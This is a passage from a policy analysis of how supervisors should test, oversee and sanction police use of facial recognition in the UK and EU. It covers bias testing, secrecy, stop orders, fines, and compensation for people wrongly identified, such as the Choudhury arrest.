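A good test uses pictures like the ones police have. For retrospective searches, these are stills from CCTV, doorbells and dashboard cameras, including the dark and blurred ones that officers submit. For live cameras, they are images of people walking in a real street. Academics from the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past cameras that Essex Police had deployed in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system found only about half of those on the watchlist. In the laboratory test described at the start, software from the same company, Corsight, found 89%. The people and conditions differed, so the tests are not directly comparable, but a force that had read only the laboratory report would have expected the cameras to find far more people than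 they did.

The tester should run the test at the threshold that police use, and at thresholds a little above and below it. Otherwise a supplier can report a low false positive rate at one setting and a high detection rate at another, even though no single setting gives both. The Home Office says that its replacement for the national algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". A supervisor should approve the replacement only at those settings, because police could lower its threshold as they lowered the old one. The government now expects to make the replacement available in 2027.

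Test results need to show both false positives and missed matches for each group, including combinations such as black women. In Chelmsford false positives were extremely rare, but the cameras were more likely to identify men on the watchlist than women, and black participants than others. This difference matters even though nobody on a watchlist has a right to escape notice, because if police find black suspects more reliably than white ones, they will arrest a larger share of them for the same offences.

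Small tests can miss large differences. By the rule used earlier for seeded errors, a tester needs about 3,000 error-free searches in a group to rule out a false positive rate above 0.1%. A finding of "no statistically significant bias" may therefore mean only that the test was small, so the report should give the highest false positive rate consistent with the results for each group.

The laboratory's figures for the national search measure the software's results before anyone has checked them. The Home Office says that trained users and investigators protect the public from the bias, but how well they do so needs to be tested separately. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong matches, and that each wrong result contains one face. In 10,000 searches for black women who are not in the database, the 990 wrong results would lead to about 297 false identifications.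 For white people, the four wrong results would lead to about one. The review would remove most of the errors, but black women would still be about 250 times as likely as white people to be falsely identified. To equalise the two numbers, reviewers would have to accept only about one in 800 of the wrong matches for black women.

HMICFRS found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that less experienced investigators did not always know they had to. The supervisor should therefore give trained users real search results with known answers, under normal time limits, and count the false identifications that remain in each group. It should then follow a sample of real matches through to the decision to arrest. This way, an outsider tests the whole process and can also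 check whether the force's own seeded tests are too easy.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias in who is on the watchlist. Laboratory tests of the software cannot detect watchlist bias, because even perfectly accurate software will lead police to stop mostly young black men if most of the people they have listed are young black men. To find this bias, the supervisor has to compare the watchlists with the offences that police say they are targeting.

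The tester should be independent of both the supplier and the police. The National Physical Laboratory met that standard, but its client was the Home Office, which decided when to publish the results. Under the government's plan, police will have to show independent evidence that a system does not discriminate. The law should also make the laboratory send its report to the supervisor and the client on the same day.

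### Secrecy, live investigations and trade secrets

Police may fear that outsiders will reveal how to avoid detection. This is a stronger reason to keep a watchlist from the public than to keep a threshold from them, because someone who knows that the threshold is 0.64 cannot measure their own score in the street. It is a weak reason to withhold either from a supervisor whose staff have security clearance.

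Under Article 78 of the AI Act, a police, immigration or asylum authority that has developed its own system keeps the technical documents on its premises. It must let the supervisor see them immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right clearance may have access. A supervisor with no cleared staff therefore cannot use this right. Vetting can take months, so the supervisor should begin it before the first inspection, and the law should set a deadline for the result.

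A log may also identify an informant or a suspect who does not know that police are watching. The force could ask the supervisor to postpone reading a particular file if a senior officer gives written reasons. The delay should end when the case ends, or after a year unless the supervisor agrees to extend it. The supervisor should publish how many files each force has held back. During the delay, the supervisor can see totals, thresholds and error rates, which do not endanger any investigation.

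Some findings will have to stay secret, so the supervisor can write a closed report for the force, the minister and a parliamentary committee with access to secret material, and a public one with the error rates and recommendations. The police should be able to propose cuts to the public report, but the supervisor should decide whether to make them. If the Home Office had made that decision, it could have cut the table of false positives and kept the sentence about "a limited set of circumstances".

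Suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping their code and training methods from competitors. That interest does not extend to how often their product mistakes one person for another. Article 78 requires supervisors to protect trade secrets, and the police can settle most of the rest when they buy the system. A contract should require the supplier to:

- allow independent tests at any time, and publication of the results
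- give the supervisor the documents and data it asks for, under a duty of confidence
- report known faults and differences between groups, including those that other customers find
- give notice of each new version, and keep the old one available for comparison
- store logs in a form that the supervisor can read without the supplier's help

Some companies may charge more or decline to bid. But the laboratory has published results for software from Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight, so independent testing has not driven suppliers away from British policing. Existing contracts may lack these terms, and a police force cannot add them without the supplier's agreement. The law could override any clause that stops a supervisor from seeing or testing a system, and give forces a year to renegotiate the rest.

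## Giving supervisors the power to stop unlawful use and put harm right

Even if the ICO had learned of the bias in the national face search in March 2024, when the first test results arrived, police might still have kept the setting that gave them more leads, as they did later that year. The ICO would then have needed a way to make them change it, and anyone police had already wrongly identified would have needed a way to find out and get compensation.

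### From a recommendation to a prosecution

The table sets out the usual powers from the mildest to the most severe. The timings are typical, and national laws differ.

| Power | Who can use it | How fast it works | How the authority can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Any supervisor | Days after an audit ends | Ignore it, or accept it and do little |
| Public declaration | A supervisor free to publish | The same day | Dispute the facts and carry on |
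| Compliance notice | The supervisor | By the date in the notice, often weeks | Appeal, or wait for the deadline |
| Temporary suspension | The supervisor or a court | Hours or days | Ask a court to lift it |
| Permanent ban | The supervisor or a court | Months | Appeal, or buy a similar product |
| Deletion of data | The supervisor or a court | Months, if police appeal | Appeal, or persuade the legislature to change the law |
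| Fine | The supervisor, or a court in some countries | Months or years | Appeal, or pay with public money |
| Prosecution | A prosecutor, or a supervisor with that power | Often years | Contest the charge at trial |

Supervisors rely heavily on recommendations. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the ICO was calling on police to follow its recommendations. The forces had already accepted them, at least in part, but a force that accepts a recommendation and doesn't act on it faces no consequences until someone checks.

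Publicity does not always lead police to stop using a flawed system. Essex Police paused its live cameras in March 2026 over accuracy and bias concerns without a regulator's order, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. But police kept using the national search after the Home Office had published its error rates. The police inspectorate later made sixteen recommendations about such searches, and Big Brother Watch complained that forces were still using an algorithm they knew to be biased.

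A compliance notice suits a fault with a known remedy. For example, a supervisor could use one to require a force that has no auditor for its face searches to appoint one within a month. A suspension is better when each day of use may harm someone else. A permanent ban should describe the use and the fault as well as the product, or the force could buy different software with the same problem.

A supervisor cannot reverse a deletion, and the deleted data may include the record that would clear someone. The supervisor should therefore first order the authority to keep the data but block access to it, and order deletion only after any appeal has ended.

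Prosecution is mainly useful against individuals who abuse a system or hide evidence. UK data protection law already makes it an offence to destroy or falsify information that the ICO has formally demanded. However, the ICO cannot prosecute government departments, such as the Home Office, under that law. Webster wants the new regulator to be able to prosecute if necessary, and to penalise organisations that refuse to cooperate fully with an audit.

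### What question 15 leaves out

Question 15 of the Home Office consultation listed 12 possible powers and duties for the new body. The body could investigate misuse, issue compliance notices, publicly declare that a force had broken the rules, receive complaints and seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). It could also publish codes and annual reports, and set scientific standards.

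The list includes no power to order a stop without going to court, and none to order deletion, impose a fine or award compensation. The body could "request" information, but the list mentions no power to compel an answer. It could seek an injunction only against uses that pose "significant risks", and where necessary it would have to act with other statutory bodies. If it needed another body's agreement before going to court, the application might be delayed by days.

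Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, agreed with everything on the list but proposed adding powers to enter premises, inspect devices, and issue warnings and reprimands. Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University, generally supports police use of facial recognition, so supporters of the technology, as well as opponents, can find the list too short. His additions would help the body discover and condemn a breach, but not end it.

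The list's provision for complaints is also weak. The body would receive them "in order to inform their investigations", so it could use Daniel's complaint about his stop as evidence of a wider problem without telling him whether police had treated him lawfully.

### Ordering a stop or asking a court

The main choice is whether the supervisor can order a stop itself, leaving police to appeal, or must first persuade a judge. The government's plan of November 2026 appears to require a judge's approval. The Home Office says the new watchdog could pursue enforcement "in extreme cases" where forces fail to comply, which could lead to a court injunction. Biometric Update described this as a power to pause deployments, but on the Home Office's wording the court would stop them. The bill may give the watchdog more power, since Webster was still asking for details of its powers two weeks later.

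Existing laws divide the work between supervisors and courts in several ways.

| Law | What the supervisor can do itself | If the authority refuses or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, England and Wales | Issue a compliance notice, which can prohibit a forensic activity until someone fixes the fault | The regulator can seek an injunction; the recipient can appeal to a tribunal |
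| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 | Issue a compliance notice to a body that breaks the code | The commissioner can report it to the Court of Session, which can order compliance or treat the refusal as contempt |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 47(2) | Issue warnings, order changes or erasure, and impose a temporary or permanent ban, as national law provides | The authority can challenge the order in court |
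| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Require correction within 15 working days at most, then restrict or withdraw the system | The authority or supplier can go to court; other EU countries and the Commission can object |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Order an organisation to stop a kind of processing, with as little as 24 hours' notice if urgent | The organisation can appeal to a tribunal; the ICO can fine it for disobeying |

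The Forensic Science Regulator can act only when an activity creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice. This power could cover a faulty face search used to identify suspects, though it would be much harder to apply to a live camera that works perfectly but scans a crowd for no good reason.

Article 47(2) of the directive requires effective corrective powers but introduces its list with "such as, for example", so a country might argue that it can leave out one of the listed powers. National law should include the whole list. Article 79 of the AI Act is designed for systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it suits a faulty product better than a force that misuses a sound one. If a force has bought good software but lets untrained officers approve its matches, a ban under data protection law is likely to be more direct.

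The last row makes the government's plan look odd. The ICO can already order a police force to stop processing people's data without a court order. The new specialist regulator would need an injunction to do the same, although it would presumably know more about the cameras. The new power is still needed because the ICO has to show a breach of data protection law, and a force might break the rules on approval or testing without committing one.

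The case for making supervisors go to court before they halt the use of an AI system is that halting it by mistake can leave a dangerous person free. A judge hears both sides and, unlike a supervisor, has no reputation for being tough on the police to protect. Judges can also act quickly, granting an urgent temporary injunction within a day.

But courts don't always move quickly, and the system keeps running in the meantime. If it took three weeks to get a contested hearing about the national face search, police would make about 17,500 more searches at the disputed setting. Going to court also costs money, and in England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. A body with a budget of £2.2 million a year, the Home Office's lower estimate, might hesitate to sue a police force over anything less serious than a scandal.

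Mistakenly stopping a lawful use also does harm. At today's volume, if police returned for a week to the higher threshold they briefly used in 2024, about 2,450 searches that would otherwise produce a candidate would produce none.

The supervisor should therefore be able to impose a short restriction itself, because there is least time for argument in the first few days. Fourteen days would be long enough to examine the evidence. Police could appeal at once, and a judge would have to rule within five working days. The supervisor should need a court's agreement to extend the restriction if the police object.

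### Fining a police force

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for a prohibited use and €15 million for a breach of most other duties, with higher limits for some large companies. But Article 99(8) lets each country decide how far public authorities can be fined, so a police force in one country could be fined for a breach that carries no fine in another. Article 100 sets much lower limits for the EU's own agencies, at €1.5 million for a prohibited use and €750,000 for other breaches.

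In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview AI, a service that searches faces collected from the internet. It also ordered the police to train staff, inform the people affected when secrecy rules allowed it, and try to get Clearview to delete those people's data. These orders probably helped the people in the photographs more than the fine did.

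In 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce. The ICO said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing penalties for public bodies. The reason for that policy is that fining a police force takes money from the people the force is supposed to protect. If the ministry makes up the loss, the fine may have little effect on the force.

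Fines make more sense for disobeying an order than for the original mistake. A force that finds and reports a fault should not lose the money it needs to fix it. A force that keeps using a tool after a stop order could pay a fine for each day of use, and the law could require the chief constable to explain the payment in public.

### Two orders that supervisors made

The EDPS used its power to order deletion against Europol, the EU's police agency. National police forces had sent Europol large datasets, which included data on people with no established link to crime. The EDPS opened an inquiry in April 2019 and formally reprimanded the agency in September 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to filter new data within six months of receiving it and to erase anything it had not linked to crime by then. Europol had 12 months to apply the order to the data it already held.

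In June 2022, before those 12 months were over, an amended Europol regulation took effect. It gave the agency up to 18 months to sort such data, or up to three years in some cases. Its transitional rules also let Europol continue to process data it had received earlier, under certain conditions. The EDPS said these rules retroactively legalised what it had ordered Europol to stop. It asked the EU's General Court to annul them, but in September 2023 the court held that the EDPS was not entitled to bring the case.

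Legislators may change a law they think is too strict, and national police had argued that some investigations need more than six months to sort through a suspect's data. The objection is to applying the change to data already subject to an order. No supervisory power can prevent this, because a legislature can amend the statute that created the supervisor. A law could at least require the government to tell legislators which existing orders a bill would undo, and to publish the supervisor's opinion before they vote.

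The ICO also acted too late over GPS tags, in this case because the Home Office's pilot had already ended. The pilot ran from June 2022 to December 2023 and put ankle tags on up to 600 migrants who had arrived in the UK by unauthorised routes. Privacy International raised concerns with the ICO in August 2022. On 1 March 2024, the ICO announced that the Home Office had failed to assess properly whether such intrusive tracking was necessary and proportionate. It ordered the department to improve its policies and privacy information within 28 days, and warned that any further tracking on the same basis would break the law.

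By then the pilot had been over for more than two months. The order still mattered because the Home Office had kept the location data and could continue to use it. The warning may also have discouraged a repeat. But the order could not help anyone who had worn a tag during the pilot, and the ICO did not impose a fine.

In both cases, the supervisor could issue an order without asking a court. The EDPS issued its order about 32 months after opening its inquiry, and the ICO about 18 months after receiving the complaint. A stop order will therefore protect few people unless the law also sets deadlines for the supervisor. For example, the law could give the supervisor seven days from receiving credible evidence of continuing harm to either restrict the system or publish its reasons for not doing so.

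### What the affected person can do

In January 2026, Hampshire Constabulary officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to the arrest, Biometric Update reports. Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces.

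Choudhury could complain about the search because he learned of it, but many people may not learn of searches that involve them. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. For police, however, it relies on the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets countries delay or withhold some information to protect an investigation. A national law should require police to tell a person that a match led to a stop or arrest, on the spot if possible and otherwise when the reason for secrecy ends.

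Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision. The Law Enforcement Directive gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with their complaint or does not tell them about its progress within three months.

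Gikay wants one place for all complaints about regulated technology. If a complaint turned out to concern only ordinary data protection, the new regulator would pass the file to the ICO electronically, so the person would not have to apply again. This would help someone like Choudhury, whose case involves two forces and at least two kinds of law. Statewatch says the ICO needs enough resources to deal with complaints quickly, which would be true under either arrangement.

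Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An arrest should qualify, but a two-minute conversation after a live alert might not. National or EU law can also restrict the right.

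A useful explanation after a wrongful arrest would say that the case began with a face search, how high the arrested person ranked among the candidates, who compared the pictures, and what other evidence police had. A statement such as "Officers used a range of investigative tools" would give none of these details.

When police are entitled to refuse someone access to their records, the directive lets that person ask the supervisory authority to check the data on their behalf. A Belgian man had to do this after the authorities refused him a security clearance in 2016 because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. The supervisor of police data told him only that it had carried out the necessary checks.

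In Case C-333/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 that such a reply is a binding decision which the person must be able to challenge in court. The supervisor must at least tell the person that it has finished checking and that they can go to court. It should also consider whether it can safely say more. If it cannot, the judge must still be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind the reply. However, a person who has been told only the minimum will find it hard to decide whether a court case is worthwhile.

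**Defending a criminal charge.** In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. If police used facial recognition, this could include a low similarity score, a list of other candidates or a reviewer's doubts. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery details of the facial recognition system that had produced his name, including its error rates. Prosecutors can disclose only what they know exists, so the police file has to record any facial recognition search.

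According to Big Brother Watch, the inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used retrospective searches, so someone could become a suspect without any documented reason. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police no longer have to log an officer's justification for consulting data, which is the part of the log that a wrongly suspected person would most want to see. They must still log when someone consults data, so Statewatch overstates the change when it objects that the Act removed the duty to keep logs.

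A person released after a false match may still be listed in the files as "identified" by facial recognition. The directive gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and police must tell the organisations that received the data about the correction. Without that notice, one force could clear Choudhury while another still treated the match as intelligence.

The directive and UK law both provide for compensation when unlawful data processing causes damage, but the AI Act creates no separate right to it. People can also sue British police for false imprisonment, but a mistaken arrest can still be lawful if the officer reasonably suspected the person at the time. Thames Valley Police says its officers made their own visual assessment before arresting Choudhury. The force may therefore be able to cite that check in its defence against his claim, even though the check failed to protect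 him.

A law could avoid this by entitling anyone police detain because of a wrong match to a fixed payment, whether or not an officer was at fault. The person could still sue for more. The payments would also give the force a financial reason to count its mistakes carefully, but they would give it a reason not to find them too, so the scheme would need an outside check.

### The police case against strong stop powers

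The most serious objection is that stopping a tool can hinder investigations. If a supervisor switches off the national search on Monday and officers receive a clear picture of a rapist on Tuesday, they may not identify him before he attacks someone else. Gikay makes a related argument that bans and moratoria prevent police from gathering the evidence needed for good regulation.

A supervisor can reduce this harm by making a narrow order. For the national search, it could keep the lower threshold for the most serious crimes and require two reviewers and independent evidence before any arrest. Some thefts would still go unsolved, but police could use the search in the cases where delay could be most dangerous. The supervisor could also let police keep testing the software on solved cases while the restriction lasts. A complete stop would be necessary only if no setting or extra check made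 the tool safe enough to use.

Police can also argue that the fear of sanctions makes officers too cautious. A force might avoid a useful tool, or tell auditors less about the tool's problems. The second risk is real, since several of the faults described earlier became known because someone in the police or the Home Office recorded them. The law should therefore punish concealment much more severely than error. A force could be exempt from any fine for a fault that it reports promptly, if it also limits the damage.

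The third objection is that regulators' roles would overlap. If the ICO told a force to delete unmatched images at once and the new body told it to keep them for a week to test for bias, the force could not obey both. Gikay warns that the regulators could also hold parallel inquiries, argue over who is responsible, or each leave the matter to the other. He would give the new body control of every issue that arises from a regulated deployment, including data protection.

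Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use* reports that the ICO, which expects to keep its own role, would instead put more specific rules in the legislation, so that all the regulators apply the same provisions. That would prevent some conflicts, but two regulators could still read the same rule differently. The law could require each regulator to consult the other before making an order, or within 24 hours afterwards in an emergency. It could also send every appeal to the same tribunal. If two orders conflicted, police would follow the more restrictive one until the tribunal ruled.

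### A biased search tool on days 1, 7 and 30

Suppose a laboratory sends a supervisor its test results for a retrospective search tool. When the person in the picture is not in the database, the tool still returns a match in 6% of searches for black women, but only 0.1% of searches for white men. Police make 900 searches a day, 45 of them for black women who are not in the database. The tool therefore returns the wrong person in about 2.7 of these 45 searches each day. If reviewers accept 30% of those results, police wrongly identify about six women in a week and 24 in 30 days.

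Raising the threshold would remove most of the difference, but the police refuse because they would lose leads. The table compares the ICO's present powers with those under the government's plan and those in an EU country. In the EU case, the system first went on sale in 2028, and a single authority with all the powers in Article 47(2) supervises both data protection and police AI.

| Regime | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
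|---|---|---|---|
| UK, through the ICO today | If it finds a breach of data protection law, the ICO issues an urgent order to raise the threshold, with at least 24 hours to comply | The higher threshold is in force, unless a tribunal has intervened | The normal period for appealing has just ended; the order stands unless the police have won an appeal |
| England and Wales, under the November 2026 plan | The new body asks police to raise the threshold and may issue a compliance notice, if the Act allows it | Police can still use the old threshold, unless the body has gone to court and a judge has granted an urgent injunction | An injunction may be in force; if the body or the judge does not think the case extreme, nothing has changed |
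| EU country | The authority temporarily bans searches at the old threshold and begins to assess the tool | The ban continues; the authority finishes its assessment and gives the supplier 15 working days to correct the fault | The 15 days ended on day 28; without an adequate correction, the authority must restrict or withdraw the tool and inform other EU countries |

The ICO could act fastest in the UK, but only if it treated the case as urgent. Under an ordinary order, police would not have to comply until the time for an appeal had passed, and an appeal would delay compliance further. The ICO's handling of the GPS pilot does not suggest that it would act within a day. The police might also argue that a biased lead is not a breach, because a person checks it.

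An advantage of the EU procedure is that the authority must tell supervisors in other countries what it has found, since police there may use the same product. In the UK, a police force in another region could first learn of the fault from news reports.

None of these regimes expressly requires police to look for the women they misidentified before the test. If police had used the tool for a year, they could have misidentified about 300 women. The force could rerun the old searches at the higher threshold and list the people who no longer appear. This would not prove the original matches were wrong, so an investigator who had not worked on the case would have to read each file. By day 30, the force should have finished reviewing the files of anyone it had arrested or charged, corrected its records, and told the women and their lawyers what went wrong.

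### What the law should contain

These provisions would let a supervisor prevent, find and correct most of the failures described so far. The time limits are proposals, except where a law already uses them.

| Minimum content | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cover any automated output that influences a decision about a suspect, victim, witness, traveller or migrant | A law limited to biometrics would miss risk scores and immigration tools |
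| Require independent approval of planned live deployments, with a request within 24 hours in emergencies | The force that wants the arrests should not be the only judge of whether to scan a crowd |
| Require tested reviewers with enough time and the power to reject an output | Training and seniority do not show that someone can catch an error |
| Require evidence independent of the match before an arrest | Two careful reviewers can both accept a lookalike |
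| Require logs of reviews, reasons, AI drafts and threshold changes | Nobody can investigate a check that left only a signature |
| Send all test results to the supervisor within 14 days | The supervisor may not know which test to ask for |
| Allow entry without notice, private interviews and independent tests | A force can choose what to show on an arranged visit |
| Fund the supervisor for several years, appoint its head for one long term, and provide a deputy | A minister could otherwise weaken it through its budget or a vacancy |
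| Let the supervisor restrict or stop a use for up to 14 days, with a ruling on any appeal within five working days | People may come to harm while a court waits to hear the case |
| Make the supervisor act within seven days of credible evidence of harm, or explain why not | A direct power is little use if it takes 18 months to use it |
| Lock disputed data away, and delete it only after appeals end | The data may contain evidence that someone needs |
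| Penalise concealment and disobedience more heavily than reported mistakes | Forces should gain from admitting a fault |
| Tell people when a match or score led to action against them, and trace past cases when a test finds a fault | A person cannot challenge a tool they have never heard of |
| Decide complaints within three months, with a right to go to court | Using a complaint only as intelligence leaves the person without an answer |
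| Pay fixed compensation for detention caused by a wrong match | An arrest can be lawful and still be a mistake |

Parliament may not accept all of this at once. The duty to send test results and the power to impose a 14-day restriction should come first, because they can limit the harm from a faulty tool while the government is drafting the codes. Neither requires a large new organisation. Until the new body exists, the Home Office could send the results to the ICO, which already has the power to act on them.
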